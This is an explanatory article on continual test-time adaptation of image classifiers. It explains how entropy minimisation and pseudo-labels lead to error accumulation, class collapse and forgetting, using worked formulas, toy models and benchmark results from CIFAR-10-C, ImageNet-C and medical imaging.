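# Error accumulation and collapse in continual test-time adaptation

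## What is continual test-time adaptation, and what counts as collapse?

Continual test-time adaptation is a technique in which a deployed classifier keeps updating its weights as conditions change, using only the unlabelled inputs it is given to classify. The aim is to recover the accuracy that a fixed model loses when the weather, lighting or sensor differs from those in the training data. Because the model trains on its own predictions, some of which are wrong, over a long run it can become less accurate than if it had never been updated. Researchers call this outcome collapse, although they also use the word in another sense.

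Continual test-time adaptation starts with a *source model*, a network trained on labelled images. A typical example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it misclassifies 23.9% of clean test photographs (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*). *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the error is 75.6% when the same photographs carry heavy synthetic fog and 97.8% when they carry heavy random noise.

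When fog arrives, the model has to make predictions before anyone has collected and labeled the few thousand foggy images an engineer could use to retrain it. The original training data may be missing too. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives bandwidth, privacy and profit as reasons why a model may ship without that data, and adds that reprocessing it during use may require too much computation. *Test-time adaptation* means updating the model using only its weights and the incoming images. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a special case of test-time learning, in which the model's state changes during use. The survey contrasts this with spending extra computation on each answer, which typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

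Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich built, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each corruption imitates a real fault or condition, such as low light (Gaussian noise), a moving camera (motion blur) or ice on the lens (frost). CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C is the hundred-class counterpart. The usual source models, all convolutional networks, are ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C, WideResNet-28 or ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C and ResNeXt-29 for CIFAR-100-C.

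### Recomputing the batch statistics

The simplest form of adaptation changes no learned weight. It relies on batch normalisation, a component that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. Inside a network, each channel (one feature detector's output) produces a number x at every image position. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β:

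x̂ = (x − μ) / σ,  y = γx̂ + β

The scale and shift, called the layer's *affine parameters*, are learned along with the other weights. The layer includes them because normalisation alone would restrict what it can represent. The mean and standard deviation are statistics rather than learned weights, and during training the layer computes them from each batch of images. After training, the standard procedure is to fix them at their averages over the training data, so that the output for an image doesn't depend on the other images in its batch.

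Fog shifts the distribution of x in many channels, so subtracting the stored clean-image mean no longer centres the values, and every later layer receives inputs outside the range it was trained for. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced the stored statistics with statistics computed on the corrupted images. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy over all of ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. With a batch of only eight images, accuracy reached 48.6% when the new statistics were blended with the stored ones to steady the estimate.

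When the layer computes its statistics separately for each batch, nothing carries over to the next one, so a bad batch harms only its own predictions. This makes batch-statistics adaptation a useful control for methods that do carry something over.

### Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels

Tent, the method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, recomputes the statistics and also trains the affine parameters. With no labels to train on, it uses the entropy of the model's predictions:

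H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With ten classes, an even spread gives 2.30 (in natural logarithms), while 90% on one class and the rest shared equally gives 0.54. Tent adjusts the affine parameters to make H smaller, so the predictions become more confident. One step goes as follows:

1. A batch arrives, usually of 64 images in the ImageNet experiments.
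2. The network computes fresh normalisation statistics and outputs its predictions, which count as its answers.
3. The algorithm computes the entropy of those predictions and its gradient with respect to every γ and β. All other weights, more than 99% of the total, stay fixed.
4. It changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

Tent updates only γ and β because the weights are the deployed model's only remaining information about the training data. When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues let Tent update all the weights, it never improved on the source model.

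The case for minimizing entropy is empirical, since low-entropy predictions on corrupted images are right more often than high-entropy ones. But across the 75 corruption-and-severity combinations of CIFAR-100-C, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss was only 0.22. Entropy also falls when the model grows more certain of a wrong answer, which is the root cause of failures in long runs. Tent nevertheless cut the error on ImageNet-C to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for batch statistics alone. On at least one hard shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

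A *pseudo-label* is a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. In the simplest version, the algorithm labels each image with its top-scoring class, sometimes discards images with low scores, and trains on the rest as though a person had labelled them. Tent is closely related, because if the pseudo-label is the full set of predicted probabilities instead of only the top class, the ordinary training loss between prediction and label equals the entropy that Tent minimizes. Many later methods take pseudo-labels from a second copy of the network, called a teacher, whose predictions can also be wrong.

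### From one shift to a changing stream

Early work tested each corruption, such as fog or snow, separately and reset the model to its source weights before the next one. Niu, Wu and colleagues compared reset schedules for Tent on the most severe Gaussian noise. Resetting after every batch gave 85.4% error, no better than the 84.5% from batch statistics alone. Resetting only at the end of the corruption gave 71.6%. So Tent's advantage comes from updates that build up over many batches, and harmful updates can build up in the same way.

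In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) objected to the existing tests because a deployed system is not told when conditions change. A self-driving car, for example, may go from sun to cloud to rain, or leave a tunnel and have its camera suddenly overexposed. They posed a harder problem in which conditions keep changing without marked boundaries, the source data are unavailable, and the model is scored on the prediction it makes when each image arrives. They also proposed a method, CoTTA, which combines an averaged teacher with randomly resetting a few weights to their source values.

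Their experiments ran the 15 corruptions one after another at the highest severity. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of Tent that restarted at every change of corruption had 18.6% error. Without restarts it had 20.7%, slightly worse than the 20.4% of batch statistics, so the learning had gained nothing overall. CIFAR-100-C went much worse, as four points along the stream show:

| Error on CIFAR-100-C | 1st: Gaussian noise | 5th: glass blur | 10th: fog | 15th: JPEG compression |
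|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 73.0% | 54.1% | 50.3% | 41.2% |
| Batch statistics only | 42.1% | 41.9% | 41.5% | 41.2% |
| Tent, never restarted | 37.2% | 51.2% | 71.1% | 90.4% |

The error with batch statistics alone is almost the same at all four points, so harder images cannot explain the rise in the bottom row. The changes do not need to be abrupt either. When Wang, Fink and colleagues let each CIFAR-10-C corruption grow and fade gradually, Tent averaged 30.7% error, compared with 24.8% for the source model.

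Continual adaptation does not always lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods, including Tent, on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without a restart and found no collapse. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.37% at the first encounter to 76.37% at the second, after 160 batches of other corruptions. However, the run was short and used only six corruptions.

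### Error accumulation and forgetting

*Error accumulation* occurs when updates based on wrong predictions make later predictions worse. *Forgetting* occurs when adaptation reduces accuracy on the source data or on conditions seen earlier. Wang, Fink and colleagues treat them as separate problems. They attribute error accumulation to pseudo-labels becoming less reliable as the environment changes, and forgetting to the gradual loss, over long adaptation, of what the model learned in training.

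To measure forgetting, Niu, Wu and colleagues adapted a model to corrupted ImageNet images and then tested it on the original clean ones. Clean accuracy fell below its starting level even when Tent restarted before each corruption. A model can therefore forget while it adapts successfully to corrupted images, and the loss shows only when it is tested on clean images again. When Tent never restarted, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images dropped rapidly after the first three corruptions and eventually reached 0%.

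*SloMo-Fast* (2025) describes a forgetting ratio that covers earlier test conditions as well as the source data. It treats forgetting as a cause of error accumulation, because a model that has lost its general features relies on noisier pseudo-labels. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that forgetting should be a primary diagnostic for practical systems. Benchmarks that score only the current image don't detect forgetting until an old condition returns.

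### Two meanings of collapse

*RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) calls a model "collapsed" if its accuracy falls below that of the same pretrained model without adaptation. This is a practical test because below that accuracy, the user would do better to switch adaptation off.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse by what the model predicts. Write Y for the true class of an input at step t and Ŷ for the predicted class. The model has collapsed from step τ if there is some non-empty set S of classes for which

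Pr(Y ∈ S) > 0, but Pr(Ŷ ∈ S) → 0 as t → τ

From here on, *class collapse* means that the model has stopped predicting at least one class that still occurs in the stream, and *collapse* by itself means that the model's accuracy is below the source model's. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses "model collapse" for the extreme case of class collapse, in which the model predicts only a few classes for all inputs.

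An invented example separates the two. Suppose that 1,000 foggy images contain 100 from each of ten classes.

| Model | Correct answers | Classes it still predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 50 in every class | 10 | 50% |
| Adapted model A | 80 in each of nine classes, 0 in the tenth | 9 | 72% |
| Adapted model B | 40 in every class | 10 | 40% |
| Adapted model C | 90 in each of two classes, 0 in the other eight | 2 | 18% |

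Model A shows class collapse, yet it beats the source model by 22 points. Model B has collapsed although it predicts every class. Model C shows class collapse and has also collapsed. When all classes are equally common, a model that predicts only k out of K classes can reach an accuracy of at most k/K, so class collapse guarantees collapse only when k/K is below the source model's accuracy. ResNet-50 gets 18.0% right on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, so an adapted model could in principle stop predicting 820 of the 1,000 classes and still match that accuracy.

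The accuracy definition also depends on how good the source model is. Press and colleagues tested EATA, the method of Niu, Wu and colleagues, at the middle difficulty of CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions), a much longer benchmark. With ResNet-50, EATA reached 35.4% accuracy, above the source model's 17.3%. With a vision transformer, it reached 38.5%, but the source model scored 42.0%. By this definition, only the transformer collapsed, even though it was more accurate than the adapted ResNet-50.

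The definitions also require different evidence. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which a deployed system lacks. Predictions per class can be counted without labels, but a class missing from the predictions is evidence of collapse only if it still appears in the input. For example, a traffic camera model that predicts no snowploughs in July may be correct.

Hoang and colleagues hold that a model cannot recover from class collapse unless all its weights are reset to their source values. Falling below the source model, by contrast, can be temporary. In the CIFAR-100-C run above, Tent was worse than the source model on the fourth corruption (37.9% error against 29.3%), better on the fifth, and worse on every one from the sixth onward.

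The two often occur together. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a method with an averaged teacher, through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions 20 times. Its error was 24.6% on the first pass, exceeded the source model's 43.5% on the seventh, and reached 70.3% on the last, when the model was labelling nearly every animal a deer and most vehicles an airplane. Another method in the same test, ROID, had 72.7% error on both the first and twentieth passes. By the accuracy definition, ROID had collapsed from the start, but its error did not grow from one pass to the next.

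## How does a model that learns from its own predictions amplify its mistakes?

When Tent lowers the entropy of a prediction, it makes the predicted class more probable, whether or not the prediction is right. With two classes, a few lines of algebra give the size and direction of this change. The effect of an update from one image on the predictions for other images is harder to work out, but it determines whether accuracy rises or falls.

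### The push on a single prediction

A two-class model computes one number for each input, the *logit* z, and converts it into the probability of class 1:

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model predicts class 1 when z is positive and class 0 when z is negative. The entropy of the prediction is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

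dH/dz = −p(1 − p)z

Gradient descent adds a step size times p(1 − p)z to z. Since p(1 − p) is always positive, this update has the same sign as z, so positive logits rise and negative logits fall regardless of the true class.

If an image has z = 0.4, then p = 0.599 and the push is 0.599 × 0.401 × 0.4 = 0.096. With a step size of 1, z rises to 0.496 and p to 0.622. This improves the prediction if the image belongs to class 1, but gives the wrong class a higher probability if it belongs to class 0. Training with a label would have raised z by 0.401 in the first case and lowered it by 0.599 in the second.

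The push varies with confidence as follows:

| Probability of class 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z | 0 | 0.41 | 1.54 | 2.94 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| Push on z | 0 | 0.097 | 0.224 | 0.140 | 0.045 | 0.007 |

The gradient peaks near p = 0.82, so fairly confident predictions, including mistaken ones, influence the update most. The gradient shrinks once the model is almost certain of a mistake, but it never changes sign.

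If the algorithm instead trains on the top class as a hard pseudo-label, the push is 1 − p for a class-1 prediction. This push is largest when the model is undecided. At z = 0.4 it is 0.401, about four times the entropy push. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) notes that both kinds of gradient vanish at high confidence. Because many predictions are already very confident late in adaptation, it proposes losses whose gradients do not vanish there.

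With more than two classes, the push on the logit of class c is p(c) × (log p(c) + H), which is positive when p(c) exceeds e^(−H). For probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the pushes are +0.125, +0.011 and −0.136. Entropy minimisation therefore lowers the logit of the least likely class first, and that of the runner-up only later. If the true class is already unlikely, its probability shrinks from the first step.

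Whether such a step helps on average depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the model gives probability c to its predicted class on many images and is right on a share q of them. Moving each logit a small distance s toward the predicted class changes the true loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class) by −(1 − c)s on each correct image and by +cs on each wrong one. The average change is

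(1 − q)cs − q(1 − c)s = (c − q)s

The loss falls only if the model is right more often than the probability it assigns to its predictions, so an overconfident model gets worse. For images like the one above, it would have to be right more than 59.9% of the time.

This calculation treats each logit as if it were updated separately. Such updates would never change a prediction, because a positive logit stays positive. Tent can raise or lower accuracy because all images share the same weights, so an update based on some images also changes the logits of others.

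### How one wrong push reaches other inputs

In a linear classifier, z = θ·v, where v is the list of an input's features and θ the list of weights. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) derives what an entropy step on one input does to another. With step size η, the weights change by η p(1 − p)z v, so the logit of a second input with features v′ changes by

η p(1 − p)z (v·v′)

The dot product v·v′ is large when the two inputs share many features. An update that shifts the model's prediction on one input then shifts its prediction on the other in the same direction.

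An invented example shows a mistake spreading. The weights are (−0.6, 1), and images A and B both belong to class 0. Image A has features (1, 1) and a logit of 0.4, so the model gets it wrong. Image B has features (1, 0.5) and a logit of −0.1, so the model gets it right, but only just. Now take one step on both images with a step size of 1:

- The push from A is 0.096. The overlap between A and B is 1.5, so it raises B's logit by 0.144.
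- The push from B itself is −0.025. B's overlap with itself is 1.25, so it lowers B's logit by only 0.031.

B ends at 0.013, on the wrong side of zero. From the next step on, B's own push also favours class 1, so the two images reinforce each other's error. This is called *confirmation bias*. The model trains on its mistakes as though they were correct labels, so it makes similar mistakes more often.

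The same overlap can also correct mistakes. If enough confident, correct class-0 images resembled A, their combined push would outweigh A's and carry A back across zero. In *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) found signs of this when they ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 50 times without a reset. Although each wrong prediction pushed its own confidence up, most lost confidence over the run. They then compared gradients between images with the same predicted class. Gradients from correctly classified images pointed in similar directions, while gradients from misclassified images agreed with them less, so the correct majority could cancel out the misclassified images' gradients.

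That protection did not last in their experiment, where Tent's error rose from 12.6% after one round to 45.8% after 50, compared with 18.3% for the source model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the majority's influence does not stop a model from training on wrong predictions. However, Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images without seeing it collapse.

An update can also do damage when the prediction behind it is correct. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* calls an image harmful if training on it shrinks the gap between the average logits of the two classes. For a linear classifier, this happens when

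ŷ v·(m₁ − m₀) < 0

where ŷ is +1 if the model predicts class 1 and −1 if it predicts class 0, and m₁ and m₀ are the average features of the two classes in the test data. The condition depends on which features produced the prediction and does not involve the image's true label. For example, in the training images of the Waterbirds benchmark, 95% of waterbirds appear against water, but in the test images the background says nothing about the bird. A model that relies on the background can be very confident for a bad reason. In the group of images where the model did worst, the quarter with the lowest entropy also had the lowest accuracy.

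### Why putting everything in one class also minimises entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues recognised part of the danger when they designed Tent. Minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the most probable class. They tried to prevent this by minimising entropy over a whole batch, using parameters shared by all its images.

Shared parameters still allow the model to give the same answer to every input. Adding a large constant to all the logits in the two-class model pushes every p toward 1 and every entropy toward 0. A classifier that is always right and puts 95% on each answer has an entropy of 0.199 per image. A model that always answers "class 1" with 99.9% confidence has a much lower entropy, 0.008, even though it is wrong on half the images when the two classes are equally common.

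*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without any useful learning. The first inflates the logits. For example, doubling every weight in a linear classifier doubles every logit, which almost always lowers entropy but never changes the answer. The second moves all inputs toward one dominant class. The paper reports both shortcuts in a Tent run on snow-corrupted ImageNet images. Since a collapsed model has very low entropy, as *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) notes, a falling loss is not evidence that adaptation is going well.

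Entropy minimisation can end with the model predicting a single class for every input. According to Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, the imbalance that leads there exists before adaptation. The shift in conditions makes inputs from different classes look alike to the network, so the unadapted model already predicts some classes too often, and entropy minimisation enlarges the imbalance. They counted predictions before and after adaptation on ImageNet-C and on breast-tissue images, using a ResNet-50 whose normalisation does not depend on the batch. For the tissue images, they trained the model on one hospital's slides and tested it on another's.

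| Test condition | Class predicted too often | True share | Share before adaptation | Share after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Tissue from hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |

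The fog case may arise because foggy photographs share a white haze with photographs of geysers. Hospital 4 is the exception, because the model began with a clear excess of "normal" predictions and entropy minimisation removed most of it. An early imbalance therefore does not have to grow, and four cases are too few to tell how large an imbalance must be before it grows.

Nielen and colleagues found stronger evidence that over-predicted classes drive the process. They kept the entropy loss but divided each image's contribution by how often the model had recently predicted that image's class. A class that accounts for a quarter of all predictions then has no more total influence than a rare one. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the same ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 32.2% with Tent to 48.8% with the reweighted loss. Tent fell to chance accuracy on a substantial fraction of hospital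 pairs, while the reweighted version did so on none.

### Two clusters that merge

Hoang and colleagues studied the loop in a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a single number X, drawn from one of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. Cluster 0 has mean μ₀, variance σ₀² and probability p₀, and cluster 1 has mean μ₁, variance σ₁² and probability p₁. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each cluster, starting with the correct values, and assigns each input to the cluster that makes it more likely.

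At each step t, the classifier labels the new inputs and then moves its estimates toward them. If it has predicted class y, the new estimate of that cluster's mean is

μ̂(y, t) = (1 − α) μ̂(y, t−1) + α E[X | Ŷ = y]

where the last term is the average of the inputs it has just labelled y. The mean of a class it has not predicted stays where it was, and the variances follow a similar rule. The update rate α is small, as it is for an averaged teacher, which this rule imitates.

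Mistakes enter through the quantity

ε = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0)

Hoang and colleagues use ε for the share of true 1s among the inputs that the model labels 0. They call this the false negative rate, but that term usually means the share of true 1s that the model labels 0. When the model collapses and labels everything 0, the usual rate is 100%, while ε equals p₁, the share of 1s in the whole stream. With equally common classes, ε can therefore never exceed 0.5.

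The analysis assumes that every prediction of class 1 is correct. All true 0s then receive the label 0 and make up a share 1 − ε of everything with that label, so

Pr(Ŷ = 0) = p₀ / (1 − ε)

The model therefore stops predicting class 1 exactly when ε reaches p₁ (Lemma 1). After that, cluster 0 covers all the data, with mean p₀μ₀ + p₁μ₁ and variance p₀σ₀² + p₁σ₁² + p₀p₁(μ₀ − μ₁)² (Lemma 2).

Theorem 1 follows the path to that state. Let d be the distance between the estimated mean of cluster 0 (on average) and the true mean of cluster 1. Then

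d(t) − d(t−1) ≤ α p₀ ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − d(t−1)/(1 − ε) )

Corollary 1 states the resulting condition for collapse. The estimate moves toward the other cluster whenever ε exceeds 1 − d(t−1)/|μ₀ − μ₁|, and the model collapses if this continues while ε rises to p₁.

Numbers make the condition easier to read. Put the means at 0 and 2, make both variances 1 and the classes equally common, and set α to 0.05. The distance d starts at 2. If ε stays at 0.1, the first step changes d by 0.05 × 0.5 × (2 − 2/0.9), or about −0.006. The steps get smaller as d shrinks, and they stop when d/(1 − ε) equals 2, which is at d = 1.8. Other fixed values of ε also lead to a resting point:

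| Fixed ε | Final distance d | Final mean of cluster 0 | Share of inputs labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

A constant error rate therefore produces a limited bias, and full collapse requires the error to keep rising. Satisfying the inequality in Corollary 1 doesn't guarantee collapse. A constant ε of 0.1 satisfies it at every step, because d approaches 1.8 from above, yet class 1 never disappears. In the last row, cluster 0 has mean 1 and variance 2, as Lemma 2 predicts.

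The update rate affects only how quickly the clusters approach these resting points. At ε = 0.1, the remaining gap halves about every 25 steps with α = 0.05 and about every 250 steps with α = 0.005. In this model, a slower update therefore improves the final result only if it also keeps ε from rising. The distance between the clusters matters less directly than the theorem suggests, because the condition depends only on the ratio of d to |μ₀ − μ₁|. Classes that are close together are at greater risk mainly because a classifier confuses them more often.

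To observe a collapse, Hoang and colleagues simulated 6,000 inputs with the same means, variances and update rate, in batches of ten. At each step, they flipped 10% of the classifier's correct 1 labels to 0. They measured its predictions on 2,000 separate inputs. The share of 0s rose gradually, ε rose with it, and the two clusters merged into the single cluster of Lemma 2. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate and its estimates approached the true clusters.

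The simulation continued past d = 1.8 because flipping 10% of the labels does not hold ε at 0.1. The clusters overlap, so with the boundary at 1 the classifier puts 15.9% of each cluster on the wrong side even before any labels are flipped. The flips bring ε to about 0.22 at the start. As the estimate of cluster 0 moves and widens, it can take in more of cluster 1, so ε can keep rising even though the flipping rate stays the same. One-sided errors set off the drift. The run without flips also had the overlap errors, but they fell equally on both classes and pulled neither estimate toward the other.

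The model leaves out most of the difficulties of a real stream. Its inputs have one dimension, the mix of classes never changes, and the researchers supply the one-sided errors. It also treats the mislabelled inputs as random members of cluster 1, whereas a real classifier mostly mislabels those near the boundary. The theory describes what happens when ε rises, but it offers no way to predict whether ε will rise in a given network.

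### A toy network in which noise decides the outcome

Press and colleagues built a small model that collapses without injected errors. It has a batch-normalisation layer and a linear layer, with two input channels and two classes. They trained it on labelled clean data, which form two clouds of points centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). To create a shift, they turned the clouds by 20 degrees and added Gaussian noise, mostly at a steep angle to the line between the classes. They also rotated all the data by 45 degrees, which mixes signal and noise in both channels, so normalisation cannot simply shrink a noisy one.

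Because the data are centred on zero, the normalisation layer has no shift parameter, and the linear layer has no constant term. The logit is

z = w₁γ₁x̂₁ + w₂γ₂x̂₂

where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the normalised inputs, w₁ and w₂ the fixed weights, and γ₁ and γ₂ the scales. Tent trains only the two scales. Their ratio sets the direction of the line that separates the classes, and their overall size sets the confidence. Combining this formula with the two-class gradient gives the change in each scale:

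Δγₖ = η wₖ E[ p(1 − p) z x̂ₖ ]

with the average taken over all the data. Where the model is unsure, p(1 − p) is close to 1/4, and the change is roughly proportional to the covariance between z and channel k. Tent therefore strengthens whatever makes the logits vary together. The formula does not distinguish variation between the classes from variation due to noise.

The researchers compared two settings that differed only in the variance of the noise across the class direction, which was 4 in one and 25 in the other. They ran Tent for 60,000 steps on 300,000 points in a single batch. With the weaker noise, the scales settled where accuracy was high. With the stronger noise, accuracy also rose at first, but the scales then moved past the high-accuracy region to one where both entropy and accuracy were low. With the separating line there, the noise spread the logits widely, which made the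 predictions confident.

Every step used the same complete dataset, so neither changing conditions nor an unlucky batch can explain the collapse. Press and colleagues tried only these two noise levels, so it is unclear where between them the outcome changes. Accuracy can also collapse without class collapse. Because the data are symmetric around zero and the logit has no constant term, the model keeps predicting each class about half the time, even when most of its confidence comes from noise.

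## What changes inside a model as it collapses and forgets?

In the two-cluster model, one class absorbs the other until every input gets the same label. Hoang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real network. As RoTTA adapted the network over 20 passes through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, a few classes took a growing share of the predictions.

### Which classes merge

CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. The network labeled most animals "deer" and most vehicles "airplane", so it could still distinguish animals from vehicles after losing most of the distinctions within each group. A model that used only those two labels could be right on at most 20% of the images. RoTTA was right on 29.7%, so it still classified some images from the other eight classes correctly.

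Hoang and colleagues traced the grouping to the source model's *feature vectors*, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each image just before its final layer turns them into one logit per class. For each pair of classes, they averaged the cosine similarity between the feature vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Pairs with high similarity were more likely to merge, so the pattern is partly predictable before adaptation starts, at least in this network. But similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain why deer absorbed horses rather than the reverse.

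### Clusters that tighten, then drift

Pulling similar images together helps for a while. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tracked the feature vectors of a ResNet-50 while Tent adapted it for up to 50,000 steps on ImageNet-C and two similar benchmarks. They used images from only 16 classes because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are nearly alike. They then grouped the feature vectors into 16 clusters without using labels and took two measurements.

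The *Silhouette score* measures how tight and well separated the clusters are. For one image it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and b the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. Halving a raises it to 0.75.

The *Shift distance* measures how far the clusters lie from where clean images would be. The researchers computed each class's mean feature vector on clean ImageNet images, matched each cluster centre with one of these means to minimise the total distance, and averaged the distances.

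| | While accuracy rises | While accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | Rises | Rises |
| Shift distance | Changes little, sometimes shrinks | Grows |
| Correlation with the change in accuracy | 0.70 (Silhouette score) | −0.79 (Shift distance) |

The Silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, so the clusters kept tightening even as accuracy fell. This is possible because the score depends only on distances between the feature vectors of test images. If every vector moves by the same amount in the same direction, the score stays the same, but the vectors may land on the wrong side of a class boundary. The boundaries don't move with them because Tent doesn't change the final layer, which was fitted to the feature vectors of clean images during training.

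The correlations compare datasets, so they do not prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy. But the account does explain how Tent can improve a model using only images that the source model misclassified, which is otherwise hard to understand. In the CIFAR-10-C experiment of Lee and colleagues, correct predictions seemed to limit the effect of wrong ones. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues removed the correct ones altogether. They took ImageNet-C images with moderate Gaussian noise, discarded the 45% that the source model classified correctly, and ran Tent on the rest for 1,000 steps. Accuracy on separate images rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when Tent used all the images. It still rose by 7.88 points when they discarded every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. Evidently, an image with the wrong label can still help to form useful clusters, at least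 in a short run.

### Clusters that have merged before adaptation

Nielen and colleagues agree that entropy minimisation tightens clusters, but trace the failure to the imbalance in the source model's predictions. In their account, before the first update, a new scanner or tissue stain can push images of one class across the fixed boundary into another class's region. Entropy minimisation then tightens the mixed region as if it were one cluster.

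At hospital 5, tumours made up 50.4% of the images but only 15.0% of the source model's predictions, so the model missed at least 70% of the tumours before adaptation began.

The study covers four medical datasets, each with several hospitals, cancer types or scan collections. A model trained on one part of a dataset, or on all but one, and then adapted to another. The researchers kept 20% of the new images out of adaptation and measured accuracy only on those, because accuracy averaged over a stream can hide a collapse near its end. They report balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each class, which is 50% for a two-class model that always gives the same answer. The results for their convolutional networks were:

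| Dataset | Source model | Tent | Entropy reweighted by predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue from five hospitals | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Tumour tissue from four cancers | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Mammograms | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Brain scans (three tumour types) | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

On breast tissue, Tent's average is slightly above the source model's, even though Tent fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, so it must have gained on the others. Reweighting did not beat Tent on the brain scans, where the source model was not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

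The evidence that clusters merge is weaker than the evidence that predictions are biased. Nielen and colleagues show the merging in two-dimensional maps of the feature vectors, but the methods that draw such maps distort distances. Predictions could also become biased without any merging, if two classes stayed well apart but shifted together so that both fell on the same side of the decision boundary.

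Measurements on individual images give the account some support. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, compared each image's feature vector h with the final layer's weights w for a class, using the distance

d = ‖ h/‖h‖ − w/‖w‖ ‖

This distance is 0 when the two point the same way. (The "neural collapse" of the title is a different phenomenon, in which each class's feature vectors line up with that class's weights late in training.) On ImageNet-C images with noise or snow, misclassified images lay far from the weights of their true class and closer to those of the predicted class. Some gap is almost guaranteed, since a network predicts the class whose weights best match the feature vector, but the gap also widened as the corruption became more severe. Heavier corruption therefore moves misclassified images further towards the wrong class, although this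 does not establish that whole classes merge.

### Growing weights and growing confidence

The toy network of Press and colleagues predicts that the adapted weights keep growing, because larger scales mean larger logits and lower entropy. The researchers tested this on a ResNet-50 at the middle difficulty of CCC. They used ETA, a version of EATA without its penalty on weight changes, and never reset the model. The adapted weights grew in every layer and kept growing long after accuracy had collapsed. They grew steeply only after the collapse, so monitoring weight size would detect it too late.

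The toy network suggests why: a small change in the ratio of its two scales can do the damage before the weights become large.

Confidence itself can run ahead of accuracy much earlier. *Expected calibration error* measures the gap by sorting predictions into groups by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports both quantities for ResNet-50, averaged over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity:

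| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics only | 33.7% | 2.7% |
| Tent, restarted before each corruption | 43.1% | 8.5% |
| EATA, never restarted | 48.4% | 14.3% |
| CoTTA, never restarted | 38.8% | 29.3% |

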